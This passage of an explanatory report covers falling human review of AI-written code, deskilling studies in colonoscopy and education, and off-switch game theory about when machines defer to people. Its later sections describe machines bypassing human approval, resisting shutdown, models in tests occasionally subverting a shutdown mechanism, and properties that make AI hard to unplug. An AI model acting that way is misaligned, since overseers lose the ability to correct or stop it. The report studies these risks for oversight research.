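An agent that does nothing dangerous can still write bad code. Programmers usually submit finished work as a *pull request*, a set of changes that a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

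The total number of pull requests tripled because the company also had more active developers, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%.

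The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, changes that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. If the company had started shipping a lot of code that immediately broke the product, programmers would have had to undo much of it, so the drop is fairly good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

It is much weaker evidence about ordinary defects. Programmers often fix a small fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and agents may have made such fixes so easy that people revert less often than before. Someone also has to discover a fault before anyone can revert it. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, and people at this company were reading less of the code. Programmers rarely revert a working change just because its code is convoluted, yet 65% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues had noticed their code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to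 maintain.

The number of failures can also grow while their rate stays constant. If a company reverts 20 of 1,000 changes one month and 40 of 2,000 in a later month, the rate is 2% both times, but its customers may have had twice as many breakdowns. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 with AI use, while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8.

Bug fixes rose faster, by a factor of 2.6. Developers may finally have had time for old faults, or AI may have introduced new ones, and the data can't separate the two. He and colleagues checked whether developers were especially likely to submit a bug fix in the two weeks after an AI-written change. Compared with new features, bug fixes were not especially likely in that period, but the test couldn't determine whether a fix concerned the same code.

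Human review has also declined outside this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that by June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for pull requests with traceable AI use, and to 46% for other pull requests. Some of these other pull requests probably involved AI too, but reviewers may also have had less time for everyone's code. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used automated review did not report less difficulty in keeping up.

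A programmer loses little by stopping one agent, since she can keep its useful edits and undo the rest. The company that He and colleagues studied would lose much more by stopping all its agents. They estimate that AI multiplied the company's output of pull requests by between 1.5 and 2.09, so without AI, output would fall by between a third and a half, assuming the developers could still write code by hand as fast as they used to.

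## Colonoscopy after the AI is taken away

Developers who let agents write most of their code may later find it harder to write code themselves. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. Much of the evidence on such skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where clinics already record how often doctors find what they are looking for.

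In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel. She checks the lining for growths called polyps, mainly while drawing the tube back out. Some polyps are *adenomas*, which can turn into cancer over the years, so she removes them. An AI system can analyse the camera's video as she works and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

The doctor can check a box the AI draws by looking at the spot it marks. But if the AI fails to mark a polyp, she will find it only by searching the lining herself, as she would without AI. If she misses it too, nothing in the examination record shows that anything went wrong.

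Clinics judge doctors by their *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Nobody knows how many of the other patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed, but patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. GI & Hepatology News' *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate* reports that this lower risk lasted through ten years of follow-up. The data suggest that some cancers found more than four years after a colonoscopy grew from polyps the doctor had missed, though doctors have often assumed that such cancers grew from new polyps.

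### Detection in four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland that introduced detection AI in late 2021. As part of a larger trial, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the system.

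The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. Before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it arrived, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it. The detection rate was 6.0 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at about six per 100 colonoscopies, so the doctors probably missed mostly less dangerous growths. But they found only about 50 advanced adenomas before and 40 after, too few to rule out a moderate decline.

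Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to a decision aid come to rely on it too much, and are then less motivated, focused and responsible when they decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used AI to help find polyps. A commentary quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025) called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling".

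It seems unlikely, though, that doctors with decades of experience forgot within three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues doubt that the doctors' skills changed for reasons unrelated to AI, because such experienced doctors would hardly change in so short a time. The same reasoning also counts against the idea that AI had destroyed their skills. If AI caused the decline, the doctors had more probably stopped searching as carefully as they could.

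### Other explanations for the decline

The patients in the later period included more men (45%, up from 38%), who have adenomas more often, but they were also slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not fully adjust for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

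The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study also rose, from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Poland had suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may have hurried more, but some of this work replaced screening, so they were not necessarily busier overall. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Patients from the waiting lists may also have had fewer adenomas than those the centres had seen more quickly.

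The date determined whether a patient was examined with AI, so doctors probably did not distort the result by saving the AI for difficult cases. But patients examined in winter may still have differed from those examined in autumn, and *Augmentation or erosion?* also lists seasonal variation as a possible explanation. The study would have been much stronger if it had included centres that went through the same winter without introducing AI.

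The detection rate on days with AI is another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, a lower share than before they had any AI. In randomised trials, AI raises detection by an average of eight percentage points, which would suggest a rate of about 36%. The doctors may have searched less carefully even with the AI on, so that it made up for only part of the loss. But the later patients having fewer adenomas could also produce this result.

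Budzyń and colleagues instead conclude from these figures that a trial comparing days with and without AI will overstate the AI's benefit if AI makes doctors less careful on the days without it. Detection on days with AI was 2.9 points higher than on the AI-free days of the same winter, but 3.1 points lower than in the autumn before.

About two thirds of the overall decline came from the five female doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women's high initial rate may have been partly luck, in which case it would probably have fallen even if nothing had changed. The researchers mention this possibility for the centres with the highest initial rates, where detection also fell most.

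In a published reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors called their work hypothesis-generating and said that better studies must determine whether the effect is real (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025, correspondence with the same title as the study).

### Follow-up studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that Norway's national registry uses because it needs no laboratory analysis.

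| Doctors | What they had to find | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | An adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, experienced | A polyp of at least 5 mm | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | A polyp of at least 5 mm | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Their detection rate of 36.3% after it was removed suggests that they kept some of the gain, but after adjustment for differences between patients, the rate was no better than before they used AI. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed. Their results are statistically compatible with a decline to about 23%, but not with a decline as steep as the one in Poland.

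Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may reduce doctors' unaided detection only while they still use it on other days, and that the effect may disappear after they stop. (Yuichi Mori is an author of both the Polish and the Norwegian study.) Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. And if AI mainly makes doctors overlook very small polyps, the Norwegian study could have missed the effect because it didn't count polyps under 5 mm.

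Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), studied a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. As in Poland, its doctors worked both with and without AI, but this study lasted three years. Detection without AI did not decline in 4,712 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived improved when working without it, while the others showed no significant change. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this a reassuring signal.

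This is evidence against the idea that switching between working with and without AI always makes doctors less careful. But doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI. The patients with and without AI were also less alike than the matching suggests. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the equally large group with AI. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura attributes this mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients, since AI is unlikely to affect whether a doctor notices a tumour two centimetres across.

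The Polish result may therefore be real but temporary, limited to some doctors, or caused by differences in who came for a colonoscopy that winter. Experiments that randomly assign people to use AI can avoid most of these doubts. The best-known so far were done in a school and in programming.

### A mathematics exam without the chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost, about fifty classes in three year groups took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, pupils practised problems on material they had already covered in class, then took an exam on it without help.

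During the practice, some pupils had only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions, written with teachers' input, to give pupils hints instead of the answer.

Pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher on the practice problems than pupils without AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had AI, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as them. These percentages are relative, so if pupils without AI averaged 30 points out of 100 on both parts, the GPT Base group would have averaged 44 in practice and 25 in the exam, and the GPT Tutor group 68 and about 30.

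Pupils often asked GPT Base for the solution and copied it. According to Bastani and colleagues, they did not notice that they had learned less. With GPT Tutor, they asked for help or tried an answer themselves more often. GPT Tutor's hints prevented most of the harm, but even pupils who more than doubled their practice scores did not learn measurably more than those with a textbook. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots were successful.

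### A quiz on a new programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar experiment with 52 programmers. All used Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the full solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took, without AI, a quiz on Trio.

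The programmers with AI were about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could be due to chance. They averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. (The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points.)

The gap was largest on debugging questions, where programmers had to find what was wrong with a piece of code, and smallest on questions about what a piece of code does. Programmers without AI had run into more errors while writing their programs and had to fix them on their own, which was probably good practice. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question, so this result is less certain than the overall gap.

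Debugging is also the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. A programmer may follow every line of the online shop's payment code and still not see why it charges some customers twice. If using AI weakens her debugging more than her reading, she may feel that she understands the code while getting worse at finding its faults.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how the programmers used the assistant. Four who let it write everything took 19.5 minutes and averaged 39%. Another four, who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code, took 31 minutes and averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and averaged 65%, about the same as the programmers without AI. Two who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods,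 so those who were keener to learn may have asked better questions.

Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to do more harm than their chat assistant, because people who use agents spend less time thinking about what to ask. The full title of *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents "improve productivity but harm understanding". In a survey described in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers said they found and fixed bugs about as often with AI as without it, but that they stepped through code with a debugger less often and lost track of what their code was supposed to do more often. They may therefore be getting less practice at working out what causes bugs.

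### Fading skill, missing skill and reduced effort

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues, as Gaube and colleagues do, that people who leave work to AI lose the practice they need to oversee it. For example, a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years may get worse at noticing a missing clause. The argument is plausible, but the studies of doctors, pupils and programmers concern different kinds of loss, with different effects on people's ability to check AI and to work without it.

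Deskilling, in the strict sense, happens when a skill fades in someone who once had it. The lawyer then overlooks faults she would once have caught, and may not know it. If the AI stops working, she will be slow and make mistakes at first, but she can probably relearn faster than a beginner. None of these studies clearly shows this kind of loss. The Polish study was too short for such a loss to be likely, and the studies in Norway and Japan did not find it. But nobody has yet followed doctors through ten or twenty years of daily AI use, when skills would be more likely to fade.

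The pupils and programmers were still learning, so they had no skill to lose. Someone who has never learned a task can't check the AI's judgement against their own, and would need training from the beginning after a shutdown. Junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) mostly said they learned less deeply through AI than through reading and trial and error. In 12 of 13 interviews, they said they no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something. The experiments provide good evidence that AI use can reduce learning within an hour or two, but they don't show whether people catch up later.

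An employer may be slow to notice the problem while older colleagues can still do the work unaided. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI use at work show how people apply existing skills, but rarely show whether newcomers are developing their own.

AI doesn't always get in the way of learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with detection AI later did better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, though the study covered only six doctors. A trainee who sees a box around a polyp learns what she would have overlooked. She still has to steer the camera, inspect the spot and decide what to do, whereas a pupil who copies a solution from a chatbot skips nearly all of the work.

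People may also keep a skill but make less effort because help is available. The overseer then misses whatever the AI misses, although she could have found it. Shutdown does less damage then, because she only has to start paying attention again. In Poland, however, detection was low even on days when the doctors could see that the AI was off. If reduced effort was the cause, it had become a habit, and the Norwegian results suggest that such a habit might fade once the AI is permanently removed.

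Putting less effort into one task can also free attention for another, which Van de Sande and colleagues call *skill reallocation*. A doctor with reliable AI might spend less energy scanning each image for polyps and more on making sure the camera sees the whole lining. The researchers consider this unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong.

Some skills may not be worth preserving. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues who had trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. An organisation can do without a skill if its fallback no longer requires it. That condition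 is harder to meet for the skills people use to catch an AI's mistakes, unless another check catches those mistakes equally well.

### Practising and testing without AI

Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals are beginning to add safeguards for physicians' skills. The most common proposal is regular practice without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend it for doctors, in routine work or in simulations, and the World Economic Forum recommends it for office workers. Both compare it to aviation. Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to use the autopilot less so they would keep the skills to fly without it.

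None of the studies above tested such practice as a remedy, for instance by giving AI-free days to some doctors and not to others. The Polish results are a reason for caution, because those doctors were already doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, and detection fell in those procedures. The Japanese doctors also worked both with and without AI, but they did not get worse. Switching off the AI may not be enough if doctors get no feedback on what they overlook. A second doctor could give them that feedback by watching a recording of the procedure, though this would take up her time.

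Practising without AI on real patients may also mean missing some adenomas, a risk that simulations avoid. If AI raises detection by eight percentage points, as in the randomised trials, doctors will find adenomas in about eight fewer patients for every 100 colonoscopies they do without it. But studies of routine practice have often found a smaller benefit or none, and many of the extra adenomas found with AI are very small. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that detection AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

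Tutoring designs that withhold answers have the best evidence. One of them, GPT Tutor, prevented most of the harm in a large randomised experiment. These designs suit people who are there to learn, such as pupils and trainees, but an experienced programmer who wants a working payment page by noon will probably switch to a tool that writes it. Anthropic points out that Claude Code and ChatGPT offer learning modes, but the experiment by Shen and Tamkin did not test them. At work, it might be more realistic to let the AI write the code and have programmers explain it before they submit it. The two highest-scoring programmers did something similar, but two people are far too few to establish that it works.

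Regular tests without AI don't teach much by themselves, but an employer can use them to find out who needs practice. Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately. A single doctor's adenoma detection rate is too imprecise for this. If she finds adenomas in 25 of 100 patients, her true rate could easily be anywhere from 17% to 34%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a decline from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 of her unaided colonoscopies from before the decline and another 820 from after it. The Polish doctors averaged 34 in the second period. Hospitals can pool the results of many doctors, but then they learn only whether the group has declined.

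Researchers also have to make sure that people don't use AI during the test. In a trial run of their experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. They solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform, where they could record people's screens.

A hospital could get more precise results for each doctor by having all its doctors watch the same recorded colonoscopies, in which experts have already identified every polyp they could find. A few dozen polyps might be enough to identify the doctors who need more practice. A software company could do the same with pieces of code that contain known faults. But people tend to try harder when they know they are being tested. A good result would show that a doctor can still find polyps without AI, but she may search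 less carefully on an ordinary working day.

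## The off-switch game and the cost of stopping

The AI that marked polyps in Polish clinics could do nothing to keep itself running. Much of the theory about off switches concerns machines that could. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, sums up the worry by saying that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine with the goal of fetching coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to prevent this even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a machine would have good reason to leave its switch alone. (Russell is one of the authors.)

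### How the game works

The game has two players, a person and a machine, and one action the machine could take, such as booking a hotel. The action is worth U to the person, and U may be negative. The machine doesn't know U exactly. Its only aim is to get the person as much value as possible. The machine moves first and has three choices.

| Machine's choice | Result if the person allows the action | Result if the person presses the switch |
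|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the person | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |

If the machine acts at once, it can expect E[U], the average of U over everything it considers possible. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it proposes the action and waits, a rational person allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. The result is then U or 0, whichever is larger, written max(U, 0). This is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average can't be less than what the machine would get from either of the other choices:

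E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring to a rational person therefore never makes the expected result worse, and makes it strictly better if the machine is unsure whether U is positive or negative. In an example from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), a robot estimates that an expensive hotel is worth between −40 and +60 to a traveller, with every value equally likely. Booking it at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, there is a 60% chance that she accepts, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

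Asking helps because the traveller's answer contains information about U. If the machine treated her answer as unrelated to U, it would never expect more from asking than from the better of its other two choices. It also gains nothing by asking if it already knows whether U is positive.

### When the person makes mistakes

A driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to show that the case for a machine deferring to a person depends on how uncertain the machine is and how well the person decides. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler's opinion is weak evidence of whether it is driving safely.

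Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −60 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 6 = 3 on average, and deferring to a person who always judges correctly is worth 9. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 9 − 15e, which is better than acting as long as she is wrong less than 40% of the time. If the machine wrongly puts the chance of harm at 1%, it will calculate that acting at once is worth 9.3 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.5e, so it will defer only to someone who is wrong less than about 6% of the time. The overconfident machine will therefore bypass people who are wrong between about 6% and 40% of the time, even though deferring to them would be better than acting.

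Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a formula for the case where the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The machine's gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and its slope π′(U) measures how strongly her decision depends on that value. P(correction) is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is larger when the machine is less certain and the person is more discerning. The second is the value that would be lost if her corrections came at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends this to any belief the machine might have and any pattern of human error.

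"The Off-Switch Game" (2016) includes a version with human error, which assumes that people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. That assumption looks optimistic for the programmers in Anthropic's test, most of whom approved a clearly dangerous command. A machine with this information and confidence in its own judgement would have little reason to ask for their approval.

Designers can't solve the problem by making machines as unsure as possible, because a machine that knows too little about what people want can't pick good actions to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making the machine less sure than its evidence justified strengthened its incentive to defer but lowered the value people got from it. The loss was steeper when the machine had more actions to choose from. If this holds outside the simulations, keeping systems willing to accept correction would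 reduce their usefulness most when they search large option sets.

The paper also assumes that the machine can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it could learn about U another way, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

### When the machine knows more than the person

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. In its main example, a woman wants her AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and the payoff is 0 if the code doesn't run.

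| Her computer | Result of running code for version 1.0 | Result of running code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before it runs the code, but can't tell her which code it has. If she has version 1.0, she faces an equal chance of +3 and −5, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, she accepts. The average result is 1. The assistant does better if it runs version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about version 2.0 code, because she can then infer the code from the question. The average rises to 1.75, even though the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time.

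If the assistant could tell her which code it has, always asking would be best again, with an average of 2. Garber and colleagues show that, in general, if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can safely make the decision alone. Between these extremes, sharing more information doesn't always lead the machine to ask more often. In a variant of the example, the assistant asks less once the woman knows her exact version number. In another game, giving the assistant one more possible message takes it from always asking to hardly ever asking.

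In these games, the assistant bypasses the woman for her own good. But Garber and colleagues point out that the games' numbers may leave out part of what a person wants, such as having a say in the decision. The model also doesn't count the time people spend on approval requests, and saving that time gives the machine another reason to act alone.

### Machines that resist shutdown

In the off-switch game, the machine's only aim is the person's good. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thornley (2024) asks whether people could build a useful machine with other goals and still keep control of its switch. Such a machine should shut down when someone presses a button, should not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proved three theorems which suggest that these requirements are hard to combine. Roughly, a machine that has a preference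 about whether the button is pressed will try to prevent or cause the pressing accordingly, and a machine that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have such a preference. The more patient the machine is, the more it will give up now to control the button later.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replies that a machine that cares about respecting human preferences would not be indifferent between obeying and evading an order to stop. Such a machine may not always do what people want, but that is a much weaker claim than saying it would be unconcerned enough to cause a catastrophe after emphatic warnings.

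In an October 2026 interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, Russell said that building machines that know exactly what people want is an unattainable goal, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026). He compared specifying a goal in advance to King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold, which also turned his food and family to gold. The 2016 paper recommends machines that remain unsure of their objectives for the same reason.

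In November, Russell described a different danger, arguing that AI picks up a survival instinct by learning from humans (Hindustan Times, *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, 2026). The inequality above does not protect against this, because a machine that values its own survival is no longer maximising U. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) cites tests in simple environments in which some leading models occasionally subverted a shutdown mechanism while a task was incomplete.

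### People who decline to use the switch

An off switch can also fail to protect people when the AI doesn't resist. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, points out that people must judge correctly whether to shut an AI down and then act on that judgement. They may have trouble assessing the AI or be tempted to keep enjoying its benefits.

Conitzer explores the unusual alternative of giving an AI the main goal of being shut down. Its designers would confine it to a deliberately weak enclosure with an off button just outside. Any ability that would worry them, such as unrestricted access to the web, should also let the AI reach the button. Until it reached the button, the AI would work on a secondary goal, such as answering people's questions.

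Under this design, people no longer decide when the AI stops, but they still decide whether to restart it. Conitzer worries that they would turn it back on and make the button harder to reach. They might also use the AI for years, come to depend on it completely, and then lose it when it finds a way to shut itself down.

Competition can also make people reluctant to stop. Fortune (2026) reports that Russell believes the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm" but that market forces prevent them. A company that stops alone may lose its customers to the others, even if all the companies would prefer to stop together.

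### Adding a stopping cost

The off-switch game gives stopping a value of 0. That is reasonable when a system is booking a hotel, but not when people rely on it. The following example is invented for this report.

A hospital uses an AI to schedule its operations, and the supplier has just updated it. Let U be the value, in thousands of pounds, of running the updated system for a month. The update has a 90% chance of working, which would make U +10, and a 10% chance of causing dangerous delays, which would make U −60. If the hospital stops the system, it pays a stopping cost C, because its staff have to schedule the operations by hand.

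Without a switch, the hospital gets 3 on average, as in the earlier calculation. Suppose it has a switch, and its staff recognise every faulty update immediately and never mistake a good one for a faulty one. With probability 0.9 the update is good and the hospital gets 10. With probability 0.1 the update is faulty, and the hospital uses the switch and loses C. Its average is then 9 − 0.1C, so the switch adds 6 − 0.1C. That is 6 when C is 0, 3 when C is 30, and nothing when C is 60.

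If C is above 60, the hospital will keep running a system that everyone knows is faulty, because stopping it would be worse. The mathematical result still holds with a stopping cost, since a rational person now gets the larger of U and −C, which is never less than U. So a machine may defer perfectly to people and still never be switched off.

Now suppose the staff notice only half of the faulty updates and mistake 5% of the good ones for faulty ones, with C at 30. Stopping a faulty system saves 60 − 30 = 30 and happens with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, for an average gain of 1.5. Stopping a good system loses the 10 it would have brought plus the 30 for stopping, and happens with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, for an average loss of 1.8. If the hospital stops the system at every alarm, the switch is worth 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3.

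| Stopping cost C | Value of the switch with perfect checking | Value with 50% detection and 5% false alarms, stopping at every alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2.55 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 3 | −0.3 |
| 60 | 0 | −3.15 |

Poor checking alone reduces the value of the switch from 6 to 2.55, and a stopping cost of 30 alone reduces it to 3. Together they reduce it to zero, because the hospital would do better to ignore its staff's alarms, even though slightly more than half of them are correct. After an alarm, the hospital loses about 27 on average if it keeps the system running and 30 if it stops.

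More vigilant staff don't always help. If they catch 80% of the faulty updates but also reject 10% of the good ones, the switch is worth 3.9 when stopping causes no loss, which is more than with the less vigilant staff. When C is 30, it is worth −1.2, which is less than with the less vigilant staff. Each false alarm does more harm as dependence grows, so a hospital that relies heavily on a system needs checks that rarely reject good updates as well as catch faulty ones.

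The example adds up everyone's gains and losses, but the person who decides may not bear them all. The manager pays for overtime out of her budget, while the patients suffer the delays. If she counts only half of the patients' harm, a faulty update looks to her like a loss of 30. With C at 30, she has no reason to stop the system even when she is certain it is faulty.

### How dependence builds up

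The worry that computers would become too disruptive to remove is older than today's AI. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that introducing computers into some human activities may be an irreversible commitment. Once an organisation has built the rest of its work around a computer, it can't remove the computer without damaging the whole. Weizenbaum thought American business and government could have survived the decades after the Second World War without computers, but came to depend on them by reorganising their work around them. He also described large programs that many people had patched over the years until nobody understood them, which left people unable to check the programs or do without them.

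David Collingridge explained why people tend not to act sooner. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that a new technology is easy to change, but people don't yet know enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are obvious, change has become expensive and slow. One of his examples was an early British Royal Commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. In the hospital's case, C is lowest when the staff know least about how often updates fail. Collingridge advised favouring technologies that people can still correct cheaply after discovering a mistake.

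Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought a more extreme version to a wide audience in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He quoted a passage predicting that people would accept more and more of the machines' decisions because they brought better results than human ones, without deliberately handing over power or losing it to a revolt. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running would be too complex for people to make, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide".

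Joy had found the passage quoted in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and learned only on turning the page that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, who had killed three people in a bombing campaign against modern technology. Joy condemned the killings but thought the reasoning in the passage had some merit. The first step of that reasoning is plausible, since physicians would have good reason to accept most diagnoses from a system as accurate as MAI-DxO. The last step is much less certain, because it depends on people keeping no other way of doing the work.

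*Can't we just unplug it?*, by the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut, grew out of a meeting at Britain's foreign ministry, where officials asked whether people could simply unplug an AI that became too dangerous. Sourbut describes six properties that can make this difficult.

| Property | Why the system is hard to unplug |
|---|---|
| Rapidity | It becomes powerful or does damage before anyone can react |
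| Imperceptibility | People don't notice its growing power, or don't realise that it is harmful |
| Robustness | It has no single part whose failure would stop it |
| Dependence | Other things that people value would suffer if it stopped |
| Defence | It can resist or deter attempts to stop it, for example with weapons, propaganda or legal protection |
| Expansionism | It copies itself or grows faster than people can contain it |

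Just one of these properties may be enough to make a system hard to unplug, and engineers build some of them in on purpose. Companies run important online services from several data centres so that the services survive if one centre loses power. This is good engineering, but anyone who wants to stop such a service then has to find and switch off every copy.

Dependence on an AI system makes people unwilling to use a working off switch. Sourbut compares such a system to a business that is "too big to fail" because its failure would do too much damage to others. Those who would suffer from a shutdown also have an incentive to oppose it, and may prevent everyone else from agreeing on one. A hospital's managers, surgeons and patients could all accept that its scheduling system is faulty and still disagree about whether to stop it, because they would lose different things.

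Sourbut expected this kind of collateral damage to be the first serious obstacle to unplugging AI. He thought the pressure to keep AI running might come as much from emotional dependence and concern for the AI's welfare as from economic need, so he saw large risks in letting people regard AI systems as friends or partners. If he is right, C includes grief as well as money, and a replacement that does the same work may not reduce C much.

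### Gradual dependence, fallbacks and threats

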